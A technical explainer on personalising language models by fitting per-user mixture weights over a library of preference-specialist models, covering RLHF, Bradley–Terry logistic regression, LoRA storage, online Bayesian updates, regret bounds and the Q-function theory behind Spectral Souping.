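# Personalising a language model by learning from a user's choices how to weight a library of specialist models

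## Users who disagree and a library of specialist models

Personalising a language model means changing its answers to suit one person. Developers usually tune a model once on many people's judgements and give every user the result. But some users want two sentences where others want a worked example, and a friendly tone that pleases one reader annoys another. One approach is to train a fixed library of specialist models, each for one preference such as brevity or warmth, and combine them in different proportions for different users. These proportions, called mixture weights, are a short list of numbers that the system estimates from the user's choices between pairs of answers. In *Spectral Souping*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained between 15 and 32 specialists for each of three tasks, then fitted only the weights to each new user.

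### Policies, rewards and comparisons

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities. A program draws the next token from these, and the lengthened text becomes the input for the next step. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor for each token:

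π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. A model is called a policy when it is treated as a rule that gives each possible response or next token a probability. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score.

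Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to fit a policy to people's judgements. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three stages. First, the developer trains the model on good answers written by people to produce the reference model, π_ref. Next, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, which is easier than writing an ideal response. The developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, r(x,y), which assigns a number to each response y to a prompt x. Finally, reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards responses with a high reward.

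Fitting r requires an assumption about how rewards produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If y_w is the response a person chose and y_l the one the person rejected, then

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of zero means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. The developer looks for the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities.

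A policy that simply maximised this reward would go wrong. The reward model is an estimate, least reliable on text unlike the text that people compared, and training would push the policy towards its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and choose π to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, and β sets the price of departing. The problem has an exact solution:

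π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

The sign ∝ omits a divisor Z(x), the sum of the right-hand side over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. For a single prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. It starts from the reference model's probabilities and adjusts them according to reward. Raising a response's reward by β multiplies its odds against any other response by e, about 2.7.

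Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula round to get the reward from the policy:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. The rest is the policy's implicit reward, which anyone with both the tuned policy and its reference model can compute. Rafailov and colleagues used this to train a policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. In a library, it also means that each specialist can score answers for the preference it was tuned for.

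### What one reward for everyone loses

Everything so far treats the people who made the comparisons as one person. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and the developer fits a pooled reward model, a single function for everyone's choices. The short answer wins 60% of the comparisons, so the best fit has σ(gap) = 0.6, which gives a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, in favour of short answers. The gap would be the same if every user picked the short answer six times in ten. The developer therefore can't tell from the fitted function which of the two populations produced the choices, or which users prefer which length.

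Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, uses the same split, with 60% of annotators preferring direct answers and 40% preferring nuanced caveats, and argues that a pooled model cannot distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split. That seems too strong, because unanimity yields a large gap and an even split yields one near zero. But a gap of zero could mean that users are indifferent or that they are sharply divided, and personalising would help only if they are divided.

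Noise in people's choices shrinks the gap further. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulated 60 users in three equal groups that favoured concise, detailed or technical answers. The concise and detailed groups were 85% consistent. A person who picks their favoured length 85% of the time has a personal gap of log(0.85/0.15), or 1.73, towards either short or long answers. In a hypothetical pool of 100 such people, 60 who prefer short answers and 40 who prefer long ones, the short answer would win 57% of comparisons, a gap of only 0.28.

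The reinforcement-learning stage can then turn a modest majority into nearly uniform behaviour. If the reference model gives the short and long answers equal probability, the gap is still 0.41 and β is 0.1, the solution above multiplies the odds of the short answer by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. Everyone then gets the short answer 98% of the time, including the 40% who dislike it. Raising β to 1 lowers the figure to 60%, but then users in both groups often get the length they dislike.

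With more than two answers, the pooled reward can rank an answer above one that most users prefer to it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is choosing. They proved that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Suppose the example also has a medium-length answer, and the 60% rank the answers short, medium, long, while the 40% rank them medium, long, short. The short answer wins 60% of comparisons against each of the others. The medium answer wins 40% against the short one and 100% against the long one, an average of 70%, so the pooled reward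 puts it first, although a majority would choose the short answer over either of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from the voting rule.

Borda count also doesn't account for how much each user gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose feedback comes mostly from high-income students. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps many students slightly but greatly harms the few who need the information.

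Some reward models allow for differences between annotators. Liu and colleagues describe several that give each annotator a reliability number, which multiplies the reward gap between two answers. This helps with careless annotators. But as long as the number is positive, the model still ranks the answers in the same order for everyone, so the 40% who want long answers remain unrepresented.

### One model each, a description, or a library

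The most direct remedy is a separate model for each user. Full copies are too large for that: a copy of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, takes up 350 gigabytes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) removes most of this cost. A neural network consists largely of matrices of numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning changes all the entries of a matrix W₀. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left W₀ frozen and trained only an addition to it, in the form of a product:

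W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is small. When d and k are 4,096 and r is 8, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. For GPT-3, with r = 4 and adapters on only some of the matrices, Hu and colleagues cut the storage for each adapted model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted models then fit in 354 gigabytes instead of the 35 terabytes needed for full copies.

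*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) applied this to people, with one private adapter per user. On Llama-2-7B, a small open model, such an adapter has 4.19 million parameters and takes up 8.39 megabytes (Sui, Malla and colleagues, *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, 2026). A million users would need about 8.4 terabytes, which a large company can afford. Serving the adapters is harder, because adding BA into W₀ avoids extra computing time but makes requests from users with different adapters hard to batch together. *S-LoRA* (2023) instead computed the shared model's part for all requests together and the adapters' parts separately, and served thousands of adapters on one graphics processor with little overhead.

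The stronger objection to private models is the shortage of data. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, say that preference training usually requires thousands of data points per user. *PLUME* (2026) warns that separate adapters often overfit or behave unstably because some users supply far less and far worse data than others. Ten choices between two answers carry at most ten bits of information, and 4.19 million free parameters can fit those choices in countless ways, most of which don't help predict the eleventh. Each user also needs a separate training run, which lengthens in proportion to the user's history.

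Describing the user in the prompt requires no training, only a sentence or two from the user and some extra tokens to process with each request. It is probably the right choice when a preference is easy to state. However, *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that models followed stated preferences less well as the context grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, gave ten models stored user profiles and set them formal writing tasks, such as a message to a tax agent, where a user's taste for jokes does not belong. GPT-5.2 applied preferences that it should have left out in 41% of cases, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 86%. Instructing the models to use only the fitting preferences lowered these rates to 22% and 13%, respectively. Fixed mixture weights could have the same problem, since the same weights would apply to both a chat and a tax letter.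 The advantage of learning from choices is that people can often pick the better of two answers without being able to describe what they like.

A library moves most of the work from the user to the developer, who has to collect preference data for each of the K dimensions and carry out K training runs, but only once. Each new user then adds only K numbers to learn. This can work only if users' wishes overlap, and Sui and colleagues give some evidence that they do. They took adapters trained separately for different people on four tasks and looked for directions of change shared by one group of users. Thirty-two directions, 0.8% of those available, captured between 54% and 68% of other users' adapter updates, measured by size. Random directions captured less than 1%. The tasks included tagging films and paraphrasing tweets, so the result may not carry over to tastes in tone or length, and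 a third or more of each update fell outside the shared directions. Their own system, which keeps shared components and only eight trained numbers per user, still outscored private adapters on all twelve of their measures.

LoRA makes the library itself cheap to store. At 8.39 megabytes each, twenty specialists take up 168 megabytes beside a single copy of the base model, and a million users with twenty weights each, at two bytes a weight, add 40 megabytes. The price of serving depends on how the system combines the specialists, for which there are three main methods:

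- Log-linear mixing adds up the specialists' log-probabilities or logits, each multiplied by its weight, and rescales the result into probabilities.
- Probability mixing takes a weighted average of the specialists' probabilities.
- Parameter merging averages the specialists' parameters, so that only one model has to run.

Log-linear and probability mixing both need every specialist's output for every token, so running K specialists takes roughly K times the computation of running one. With log-linear mixing, a single specialist can nearly block a token by giving it a very low probability. For example, if two specialists each have a weight of one half and give a token probabilities of 50% and 0.1%, probability mixing gives it about 25%, while log-linear mixing gives it about 2% before rescaling.

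### The problem to solve

The input is a library of K specialists, π₁ to π_K, all trained from the same reference model, and n comparisons from one user. Each comparison consists of a prompt, the response the user chose and the response they rejected. The task is to learn the vector of mixture weights, λ = (λ₁, …, λ_K), and combine the specialists according to λ into a personalised model.

These weights can differ from the reward weights w, which express how much the user cares about each of several reward functions. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate w and leave the policies out of the fit. No choice of λ can supply a quality that the library lacks, so a user who wants answers in verse gets little from specialists in brevity and warmth. For preferences the library can serve, K is small enough that a few dozen comparisons are informative. When the specialists' scores are fixed and enter the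 Bradley–Terry model as a weighted sum, finding λ is a convex logistic regression.

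## Learning the weights by logistic regression

Logistic regression is the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a few measurements. Here the outcome is which of two answers the user chose, and the K measurements are the differences between each specialist's scores for those answers. The loss is convex, meaning its surface is shaped like a bowl, possibly with a flat bottom, so a method that keeps moving downhill in suitable steps approaches the lowest value from any starting point.

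### From specialists to a choice probability

Specialist k's score is the computable part of its implicit reward:

s_k(x,y) = β log(π_k(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The rest depends only on the prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that leaving it out doesn't change the optimal policy.

Now suppose that the user's reward is a weighted sum of these scores, λ_1 s_1 + … + λ_K s_K. Putting this sum into the formula for the optimal policy, with the same β, gives

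π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × ∏_k (π_k(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^λ_k / Z_λ(x).

This is log-linear mixing applied to whole responses. Setting every weight to zero gives the reference model, and setting one specialist's weight to one and the rest to zero gives that specialist. A negative weight moves the policy away from a specialist. The normaliser Z_λ(x) sums over all possible responses, which means 10^500 terms for 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

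Fitting the weights never requires that sum. Taking logarithms gives the mixture's own implicit reward:

β log(π_λ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = Σ_k λ_k s_k(x,y) − β log Z_λ(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. Let Δ be the vector of score differences, with Δ_k = s_k(x,y_w) − s_k(x,y_l). The Bradley–Terry model then gives

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(λ·Δ), where λ·Δ = λ_1Δ_1 + … + λ_KΔ_K.

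At this level the mixture weights equal the reward weights, so λ_k is both how much the user cares about dimension k and the exponent on specialist k in the policy. The unknown prompt terms cancel only when the user compares a pair of answers, so a thumbs-up on a single response would leave them in the formula.

As an example, take a library with one specialist in brevity and one in warmth, both trained with β = 0.1. A user picks a short answer over a long one, and the three models give the two answers these log-probabilities:

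| Model | Short answer (chosen) | Long answer (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −90 |
| Brevity specialist | −30 | −100 |
| Warmth specialist | −45 | −85 |

The brevity specialist raises the short answer by 10 and lowers the long one by 10. Multiplying by β gives scores of 1 and −1, a difference of 2. The warmth specialist's scores are −0.5 and 0.5, a difference of −1. So Δ = (2, −1), which means the user chose the briefer, less warm answer.

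Running every specialist on both answers takes the most computation, but it has to happen only once per comparison because the scores don't depend on λ. For 20 specialists and 30 comparisons, the regression works from a table of 600 numbers.

Chow and colleagues include β in the score differences in their main text, as here, but divide the differences by β in their appendix, which would turn (2, −1) into (20, −10). The policy uses λ as exponents, so an implementation has to keep to one convention or convert the weights before deployment.

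A score also measures whatever a specialist's training changed, which may not be what its label describes. If the training examples for brevity were also blunt, the brevity specialist will give higher scores to blunt answers, and a user who likes short, kind answers may end up with a low weight on it.

### Why the fit is convex

The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the user's choice:

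ℓ(λ) = log(1 + exp(−λ·Δ)).

Writing σ for σ(λ·Δ), its gradient and its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, are

∇ℓ = −(1 − σ)Δ and H = σ(1 − σ)ΔΔᵀ.

A step against the gradient moves λ in the direction of Δ, and moves it further the more the choice came as a surprise. If the model gave the choice a probability of 0.99, the comparison hardly matters. In the Hessian, ΔΔᵀ is the K × K table whose entry in row j and column k is Δ_jΔ_k. The curvature of the loss along any direction v is

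vᵀHv = σ(1 − σ)(v·Δ)²,

which is never negative. That makes the loss for one comparison convex, and a sum of convex losses is convex too.

The same formula shows when two different weight vectors can fit equally well. The total curvature along v is zero only if v·Δ = 0 for every comparison, meaning that no pair of answers differed in that direction. If the score differences span the K-dimensional space, there is no such direction and the loss has at most one minimum. Otherwise the loss is constant along some direction, so any minimum is one of many. Suppose that a library contains a "brief" and a "direct" specialist whose score differences are always equal. Then only the sum of their weights affects the loss, so (1, 0) fits as well as (0, 1).

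Large libraries make this likely. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 29 specialists for summarising radiology reports. They prove that n comparisons inform at most n directions in the space of weights. Because their 29 weights sum to one, they can vary in 28 directions, so ten comparisons leave at least 18 without direct evidence. If every pair differs in the same few ways, even a thousand comparisons provide no direct evidence about the other directions.

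The pairs also affect the learned weights when the Bradley–Terry model is only roughly right, as it probably is for most people. Shen and colleagues show that, as the amount of data grows, the fitted weights approach those whose predictions are closest to the user's real choice probabilities, averaged over the kinds of pairs in the data. Two users with identical tastes could therefore get different weights if one compared only summaries that differed in length and the other compared summaries that differed in tone.

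### Separable data, penalties and constraints

If the vectors Δ span the space, the loss has at most one minimum, but it may have none. If some λ makes λ·Δ positive for every comparison, the data are perfectly separable. Each doubling of that λ then brings every predicted probability closer to one and lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite weights minimise it.

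When there are few comparisons, the data are usually separable. If there are no more comparisons than specialists and the comparisons' score differences are linearly independent, some λ satisfies λ·Δ = 1 for every comparison, so the data are separable whatever the user chose. Even with 40 comparisons and 20 specialists, a user who chose by coin toss would produce separable data half of the time, by a counting theorem for points in general position that Thomas Cover published in 1965. A perfect fit to a few dozen choices is therefore weak evidence that the library describes the user.

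Suppose the user makes a second choice with Δ = (1, 2), picking an answer that is a little briefer and much warmer. The weights (3, 1) give each choice a probability of 99.3%, and (30, 10) fits even better. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) cites the general result that, on separable data, gradient descent makes the weight vector grow without limit while its direction converges to the one with the widest margin, which here is (3, 1).

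One remedy is to add a penalty, (ρ/2)‖λ‖², where ‖λ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. It adds ρ to the curvature in every direction, so exactly one minimum exists even without any data. Shenfeld and colleagues use this kind of penalty when they fit a new user's weights. With ρ = 1, the two choices above give λ of about (0.71, 0.24). In directions where the data give no evidence, the penalty pulls the weights to zero, which moves the model towards the reference model.

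Another remedy is to restrict the weights to a bounded convex set, which keeps the problem convex. Chow and colleagues limit the sum of the weights' absolute values (the l1 norm) and allow negative weights. With a limit of 1, the first choice alone gives λ = (1, 0), which uses only the brevity specialist, because that point maximises λ·Δ. Adding the second choice leaves λ at (1, 0), even though the user picked a much warmer answer in that choice.

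Such jumps to a corner make the weights sensitive to which comparisons are in the data. Shen and colleagues adapted this l1-constrained fit to their own reward scores and measured the average l1 distance between weights fitted to three different samples of a simulated user's choices. For radiology summaries, the distance was 1.83 out of a possible 2 with 10 comparisons, so the samples produced almost unrelated weights. With 500 comparisons it fell to 0.21. Steady weights are useful for describing the user, but simulated users preferred the models built from the l1-constrained weights to those from Shen and colleagues' own, much steadier Bayesian method in 14 of 15 combinations of task and number of comparisons.

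A third option is to restrict the weights to the simplex, where they are all zero or more and sum to one. This rules out the negative weight that a user who dislikes warmth might need, and it also fixes the overall length of λ.

### Strength of taste and noise in the choices

If two users see only pairs with Δ = (2, 0), one answer is always briefer by the same amount. If one user picks the briefer answer 75% of the time and the other 95%, the best-fitting brevity weights are log(3)/2 = 0.55 and log(19)/2 = 1.47. The second user may care more about brevity, or may care just as much and read more carefully. The choices alone can't show which, because the Bradley–Terry choice probability is σ(w·Δ/τ), where w is the reward weights and τ is the noise, and it depends only on the ratio w/τ.

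This doesn't affect predictions of the user's choices, but it matters when building the policy, because the exponents in π_λ set how far the model moves from the reference. The careless user gets a model a bit more than halfway from the reference to the brevity specialist, and the careful user gets one that exaggerates the specialist's tendencies. An l1 limit of 1 would cut the careful user's weight to 1 and leave the careless user's unchanged. The ratios between a user's weights are a safer guide to taste than their size.

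Shen and colleagues separate the two by putting w on the simplex and estimating τ as well. They rescale each vector of score differences so that its largest entry is 1. Without τ, this would confine every choice probability to between 27% and 73%, and the model could hardly describe a decisive user. The loss is no longer convex in w and τ together, but it is convex in the ratio w/τ. One can fit that ratio with its entries constrained to be nonnegative, then divide it by its sum to recover w.

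### Updating after every choice

Refitting from scratch after each answer is wasteful, and a single best λ doesn't indicate how much is still unknown. In their appendix, Chow and colleagues give an update that keeps a Gaussian distribution over λ, with a mean λ̄ and a covariance matrix S. After a new comparison with score difference Δ, it calculates

S_new⁻¹ = S⁻¹ + σ(1 − σ)ΔΔᵀ
λ̄_new = λ̄ + (1 − σ) S_new Δ,

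where σ = σ(λ̄·Δ) is the probability that the old mean gave to the choice. The first line adds the comparison's Hessian to the precision, the inverse of the covariance. The second moves the mean along Δ in proportion to the surprise, and moves it further in directions that are still uncertain.

Start with a mean of (0, 0) and the identity matrix as covariance, and take the first choice, Δ = (2, −1). The old mean gives it a probability of 0.5, so σ(1 − σ) = 0.25 and

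S_new⁻¹ = [1, 0; 0, 1] + 0.25 × [4, −2; −2, 1] = [2, −0.5; −0.5, 1.25],

where a semicolon separates the rows. Inverting this gives S_new = [0.556, 0.222; 0.222, 0.889]. Multiplying by Δ gives (0.889, −0.444), and half of that is the new mean, (0.444, −0.222). The fitted probability of the choice is now σ(1.11) = 0.75.

The second choice has Δ = (1, 2). The current mean gives λ̄·Δ = 0.444 − 0.444 = 0, so the model again predicts a probability of 0.5. The precision becomes [2.25, 0; 0, 2.25] and the mean moves by (0.222, 0.444) to (0.667, 0.222), which changes the weight on warmth from negative to positive. Both choices now have a fitted probability of 0.75. The weights lie in the widest-margin direction, (3, 1), but their length is finite.

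Each weight has a standard deviation of 0.667, so a 90% interval runs from −0.43 to 1.76 for brevity and from −0.87 to 1.32 for warmth. Both intervals include zero, so two choices aren't enough to establish whether either weight is positive or negative.

The update replaces the true loss with a quadratic approximation at the old mean, so it stops slightly short of the penalised minimum of (0.71, 0.24), and its result generally depends on the order of the comparisons. Chow and colleagues suggest repeating the step with σ recomputed at the new mean. To reach the exact minimum, a repeated step must also include the pull back towards the old mean, which is missing from their printed formula.

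The starting covariance is also an assumption that affects the result. If we keep the identity matrix but measure Δ in the appendix's units, as (20, −10), the fitted probability after the first choice is 0.88 instead of 0.75. Shen and colleagues tested the update in simulations, starting from the identity matrix and with score differences rescaled to between −1 and 1. After 10 comparisons, its nominal 90% intervals contained the true values 99.9% of the time and had an average width of 3.04. The starting distribution's 90% intervals are 3.29 wide, so ten comparisons narrowed them by only 8%. The simulation drew the true weights from the much narrower prior of Shen and colleagues' own method, which makes any wide starting distribution look overcautious. Still, with a library of 16 to 29 specialists, ten choices evidently don't determine individual weights precisely.

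### What regret bounds promise

Online convex optimisation studies this kind of round-by-round learning without assuming that the user follows any model. In each round the system chooses some λ, receives the comparison and incurs the loss ℓ. Its regret after n rounds is its total loss minus that of the best fixed λ of length at most B, chosen in hindsight. We assume for now that every Δ has length at most 1.

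Convexity alone is enough to bound the regret of gradient descent. Let λ* be the best fixed vector. By convexity, the excess loss in a round is at most g·(λ − λ*), where g is that round's gradient. A step of size η against the gradient changes the squared distance to λ* by −2η g·(λ − λ*) + η²‖g‖², and ‖g‖ is at most 1. Summing over n rounds bounds the regret by B²/(2η) + ηn/2, which equals B√n for the best step size. With B = 1 and 100 comparisons, the regret is at most 10, while a system that always predicts 50% has a total loss of 69.

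Methods that also use the curvature can reach a regret that grows only with log n, but the curvature σ(1 − σ) is almost zero when predictions are confident. As a result, the regret bound for the standard second-order method, the online Newton step, contains a factor of e^B. Hazan, Koren and Levy (2014) showed in *Logistic Regression* that, with two or more weights and n no larger than about e^B, no method that chooses a single λ in each round can guarantee a regret below the order of √(Bn).

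Averaging gets around this. Instead of choosing one λ, the system predicts with the average of σ(λ·Δ) over many plausible λ, and in general no single λ makes the same predictions. *Logistic Regression* (2018), a different paper with the same main title, used this to escape the lower bound, but at an enormous computing cost. Jézéquel, Gaillard and Rudi (2020), in *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression*, found a fast method with a somewhat weaker bound, also without committing to a single λ. Di Gennaro and colleagues average over a Gaussian distribution and cut the cost of the near-optimal bound. Up to constant factors, and up to logarithms in the last column, they list these guarantees:

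| Method | Regret | Total computation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | B√n | n |
| Online Newton step | K e^B log n | n |
| Jézéquel and colleagues | K B log n | n B² |
| Averaging, 2018 version | K log(Bn) | B¹⁸ n³⁷ |
| Averaging, Di Gennaro and colleagues | K log(Bn) | B³ n⁵ |

The better rates help little when there are only a few dozen choices. Applying the averaging argument to a Gaussian with identity covariance gives a regret of at most B²/2 + (K/2) log(1 + n/(4K)). With 20 specialists, B = 1 and 100 comparisons, this bound is 8.6, only slightly better than the 10 for gradient descent. After 10,000 comparisons it is 49, compared with 100 for gradient descent. Averaging predicts choices without producing the single λ that a mixed policy needs, so the limits on single-λ methods still apply in deployment.

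The update by Chow and colleagues is nearly the same as the extended Kalman filter, a method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. *Logarithmic Regret for parameter-free Online Logistic Regression* (de Vilmarest and Wintenberger, 2019) proves that the filter's expected regret grows as log n if the logistic model is correct and the user's weights stay constant. *Stochastic Online Optimization using Kalman Recursion* (2020) analyses a version that sets a slowly shrinking minimum for σ(1 − σ), so that a comparison whose outcome the filter predicts with near certainty still has some effect.

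In all these bounds, B stands for the length of λ times the length of Δ. Scores add up over the tokens of a response, so raw differences can be large, and a factor such as e^B can make a bound useless. Rescaling Δ helps, but the weights must then grow to make the same predictions. For separable data, Di Gennaro and colleagues show that their method's regret stops depending on B once B is large enough, and then grows only with the logarithm of the inverse margin. According to *Tight Stochastic Sequential Covers for General VC Classes with Unknown i.i.d. Features* (2026), it remains open whether logistic regression with unrestricted weights can have a logarithmic bound that depends only on K and n when the score differences are drawn one at a time from an unknown distribution. All these results concern how well the system predicts choices, not how much the user likes the answers.

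### Where convexity stops

Fitting the weights to past choices is a convex problem, so it finds the best weights for the loss being minimised. This guarantees nothing about the deployed model unless the scores are fixed and the mixing is over whole responses, which are the assumptions behind the loss.

The scores don't stay fixed if we train the library and the weights together. Shenfeld and colleagues do this when they first learn their reward functions from many users, and they point out that the problem is bilinear because each prediction multiplies an unknown weight by an unknown score. With one weight λ and one score Δ, the loss log(1 + exp(−λΔ)) is 0.31 at λ = Δ = 1 and at λ = Δ = −1, but 0.69 halfway between, where both are zero. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so this loss isn't convex. Shenfeld and colleagues report many local minima and results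 that vary with the starting point. Once they freeze the reward functions, fitting a new user is convex again.

Mixing token by token breaks the cancellation. A system can't normalise over 10^500 responses, so Chow and colleagues combine the logits at each step:

logit_λ = (1 − Σ_k λ_k) logit_ref + Σ_k λ_k logit_k.

Turning these into probabilities requires a separate normaliser, Z_λ(x, y_<t), at every step t, where y_<t is the text so far. The consequences follow directly from this definition; the derivation is not a published theorem. Multiplying the token probabilities and subtracting the implicit rewards of the two responses gives

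λ·Δ − β [Σ_t log Z_λ(x, y_w,<t) − Σ_t log Z_λ(x, y_l,<t)].

The normalisers cancel only while the two responses share the same opening words. After that they belong to different texts, and all of them depend on λ. Each log Z_λ is convex in λ, but these terms enter the loss with a plus sign for the chosen response and a minus sign for the rejected one, and the difference between two convex functions need not be convex. Maximising the probability of the chosen texts alone would remove the minus sign and keep the loss convex, but it would ignore what the user rejected.

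A small example shows that the two kinds of mixing can give different results. Two specialists both start with token A or B with equal probability. After A, their probabilities for the rest of the response are identical. After B, one continues with C 90% of the time and D 10%, while the other does the reverse. With weights of one half each, mixing whole responses gives A a relative weight of 0.5, and BC and BD 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.15 each. After normalising, the response starts with A 62.5% of the time. Token-by-token mixing doesn't take the later disagreement into account when choosing the first token, so the response starts with A only 50% of the time.

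A developer can therefore keep the convex loss and deploy a policy slightly different from the one the loss describes, or fit the deployed policy itself and lose the guarantee of finding the best weights. Chow and colleagues take the first route. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) combines specialists using weights that the user supplies. It also starts from whole responses, then switches to picking the best token at each step, and describes the resulting drop in performance as small.

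Parameter merging departs further from the assumptions, because a network's outputs are not linear in its parameters. With LoRA adapters, linearity can fail even before the first non-linear layer. Shen and colleagues average the adapters' factors B and A separately and then multiply the averages, so the weights enter the product twice. Suppose two adapters have a single number in each factor, with B = A = 1 in one and B = A = −1 in the other. Each adds BA = 1 to the model, but the averaged factors are zero, so the merged adapter does nothing. Because the weight on a single adapter is squared, a weight of −1 adds the adapter's effect instead of subtracting it. Averaging the products BA avoids both problems, but the layers that follow are still non-linear.

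Shen and colleagues therefore state as a separate assumption that the user's reward weights are also the best merging weights, and they tested this assumption on image captions. For each fitted w, they compared the model merged with those weights with 21 single specialists, a uniform merge and 20 random merges. They picked the alternative with the highest fitted reward on half of the images and evaluated it on the other half. The chosen alternative was always a single specialist, and it beat the model merged with w in 125 of 126 cases.

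On radiology summaries, however, simulated users judged the answers. After 100 comparisons, the merged models' win rate against a uniform merge was 53.5 percentage points higher than that of candidates picked for their fitted reward. The two experiments used different tasks and selection procedures, so they don't establish that a higher fitted reward makes answers worse. But fitted reward would have been a poor guide to which summaries these simulated users preferred, and a developer has to generate answers and have users judge them to find out which ones they prefer.

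## Spectral Souping: weighting policies online

Spectral Souping, a system Chow and colleagues built at Google, learns a user's weights from their choices between whole responses but mixes the specialists one token at a time. "Soup" is an informal name for a blend of several trained models. To justify the blend, Chow and colleagues treat writing as a series of decisions and ask how the best decisions for one reward relate to the best decisions for another. Their theory has gaps, some of which affect any system that adds specialists' logits.

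### Writing as a series of decisions

In reinforcement learning, a task consists of states, actions and rewards. *From r to Q* (2024) applies these terms to a language model: the state s is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action a is the next token. Appending a to s gives the next state, s′. Nothing else happens between one token and the next, so all the randomness comes from the model's own choices. Chow and colleagues use the same description and look for the policy that maximises

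E[Σ_t (r(s_t,a_t) − β KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t)))].

This is the earlier objective with the reward and the penalty split up token by token.

A token's own reward doesn't settle whether it is a good choice, because the token also limits which texts can follow. An opening like "There are seven reasons" is short in itself but commits the answer to being long. The soft Q-function, Q(s,a), takes this into account. It adds the token's reward to the value V of the text that the token leads to, assuming that the model chooses optimally from there on:

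Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)
V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)
π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β).

V is zero once the response has ended, so one can compute it by working backwards from the last token. V(s) lies between the reference model's average of the Q-values and the highest of them, hence the word "soft". For example, if two tokens are equally likely under the reference model and have Q-values of 2 and 0, then V is 1.05 when β is 10, 1.43 when β is 1 and 1.93 when β is 0.1.

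The last of the three formulas connects Q-functions to logits. Specialist k's logits are the reference model's logits plus Q_k/β, apart from an amount that is the same for every token and so has no effect on the probabilities. Adding up logits therefore means adding up Q-functions, and Chow and colleagues define the mixed policy as

π_λ(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp(Σ_k λ_k Q_k(s,a)/β′), with β Σ_k |λ_k| ≤ β′.

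The second temperature, β′, keeps the mixture from moving too far from the reference model. If β′ equals β, this is the same logit mixing as before, and the weights' absolute values can sum to at most one.

Suppose a user's reward is r_w = Σ_k w_k r_k. The best policy for this user requires Q_w, the Q-function for r_w. Mixing works perfectly if some weighted sum of Q_1 to Q_K gives the same differences between token values as Q_w.

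### The claim that Q-functions are linear

The last layer of a language model turns a text s into a vector of d features, ψ(s). The logit of token a is then ψ(s)ᵀν_ref(a), where ν_ref(a) is a vector that belongs to the token. Chow and colleagues make two assumptions. One is that rewards are linear in the features of the text that includes the new token, so that r(s,a) = ψ((s,a))ᵀν_r for some vector ν_r. The other is "L-step decodability", which means that the distribution of what comes next depends only on the last L steps. From these they derive a lemma: every optimal Q-function is linear in the same features, or

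Q*(s,a) = ψ((s,a))ᵀν,

where the vector ν depends on the reward, on β and on the reference model, but not on the text.

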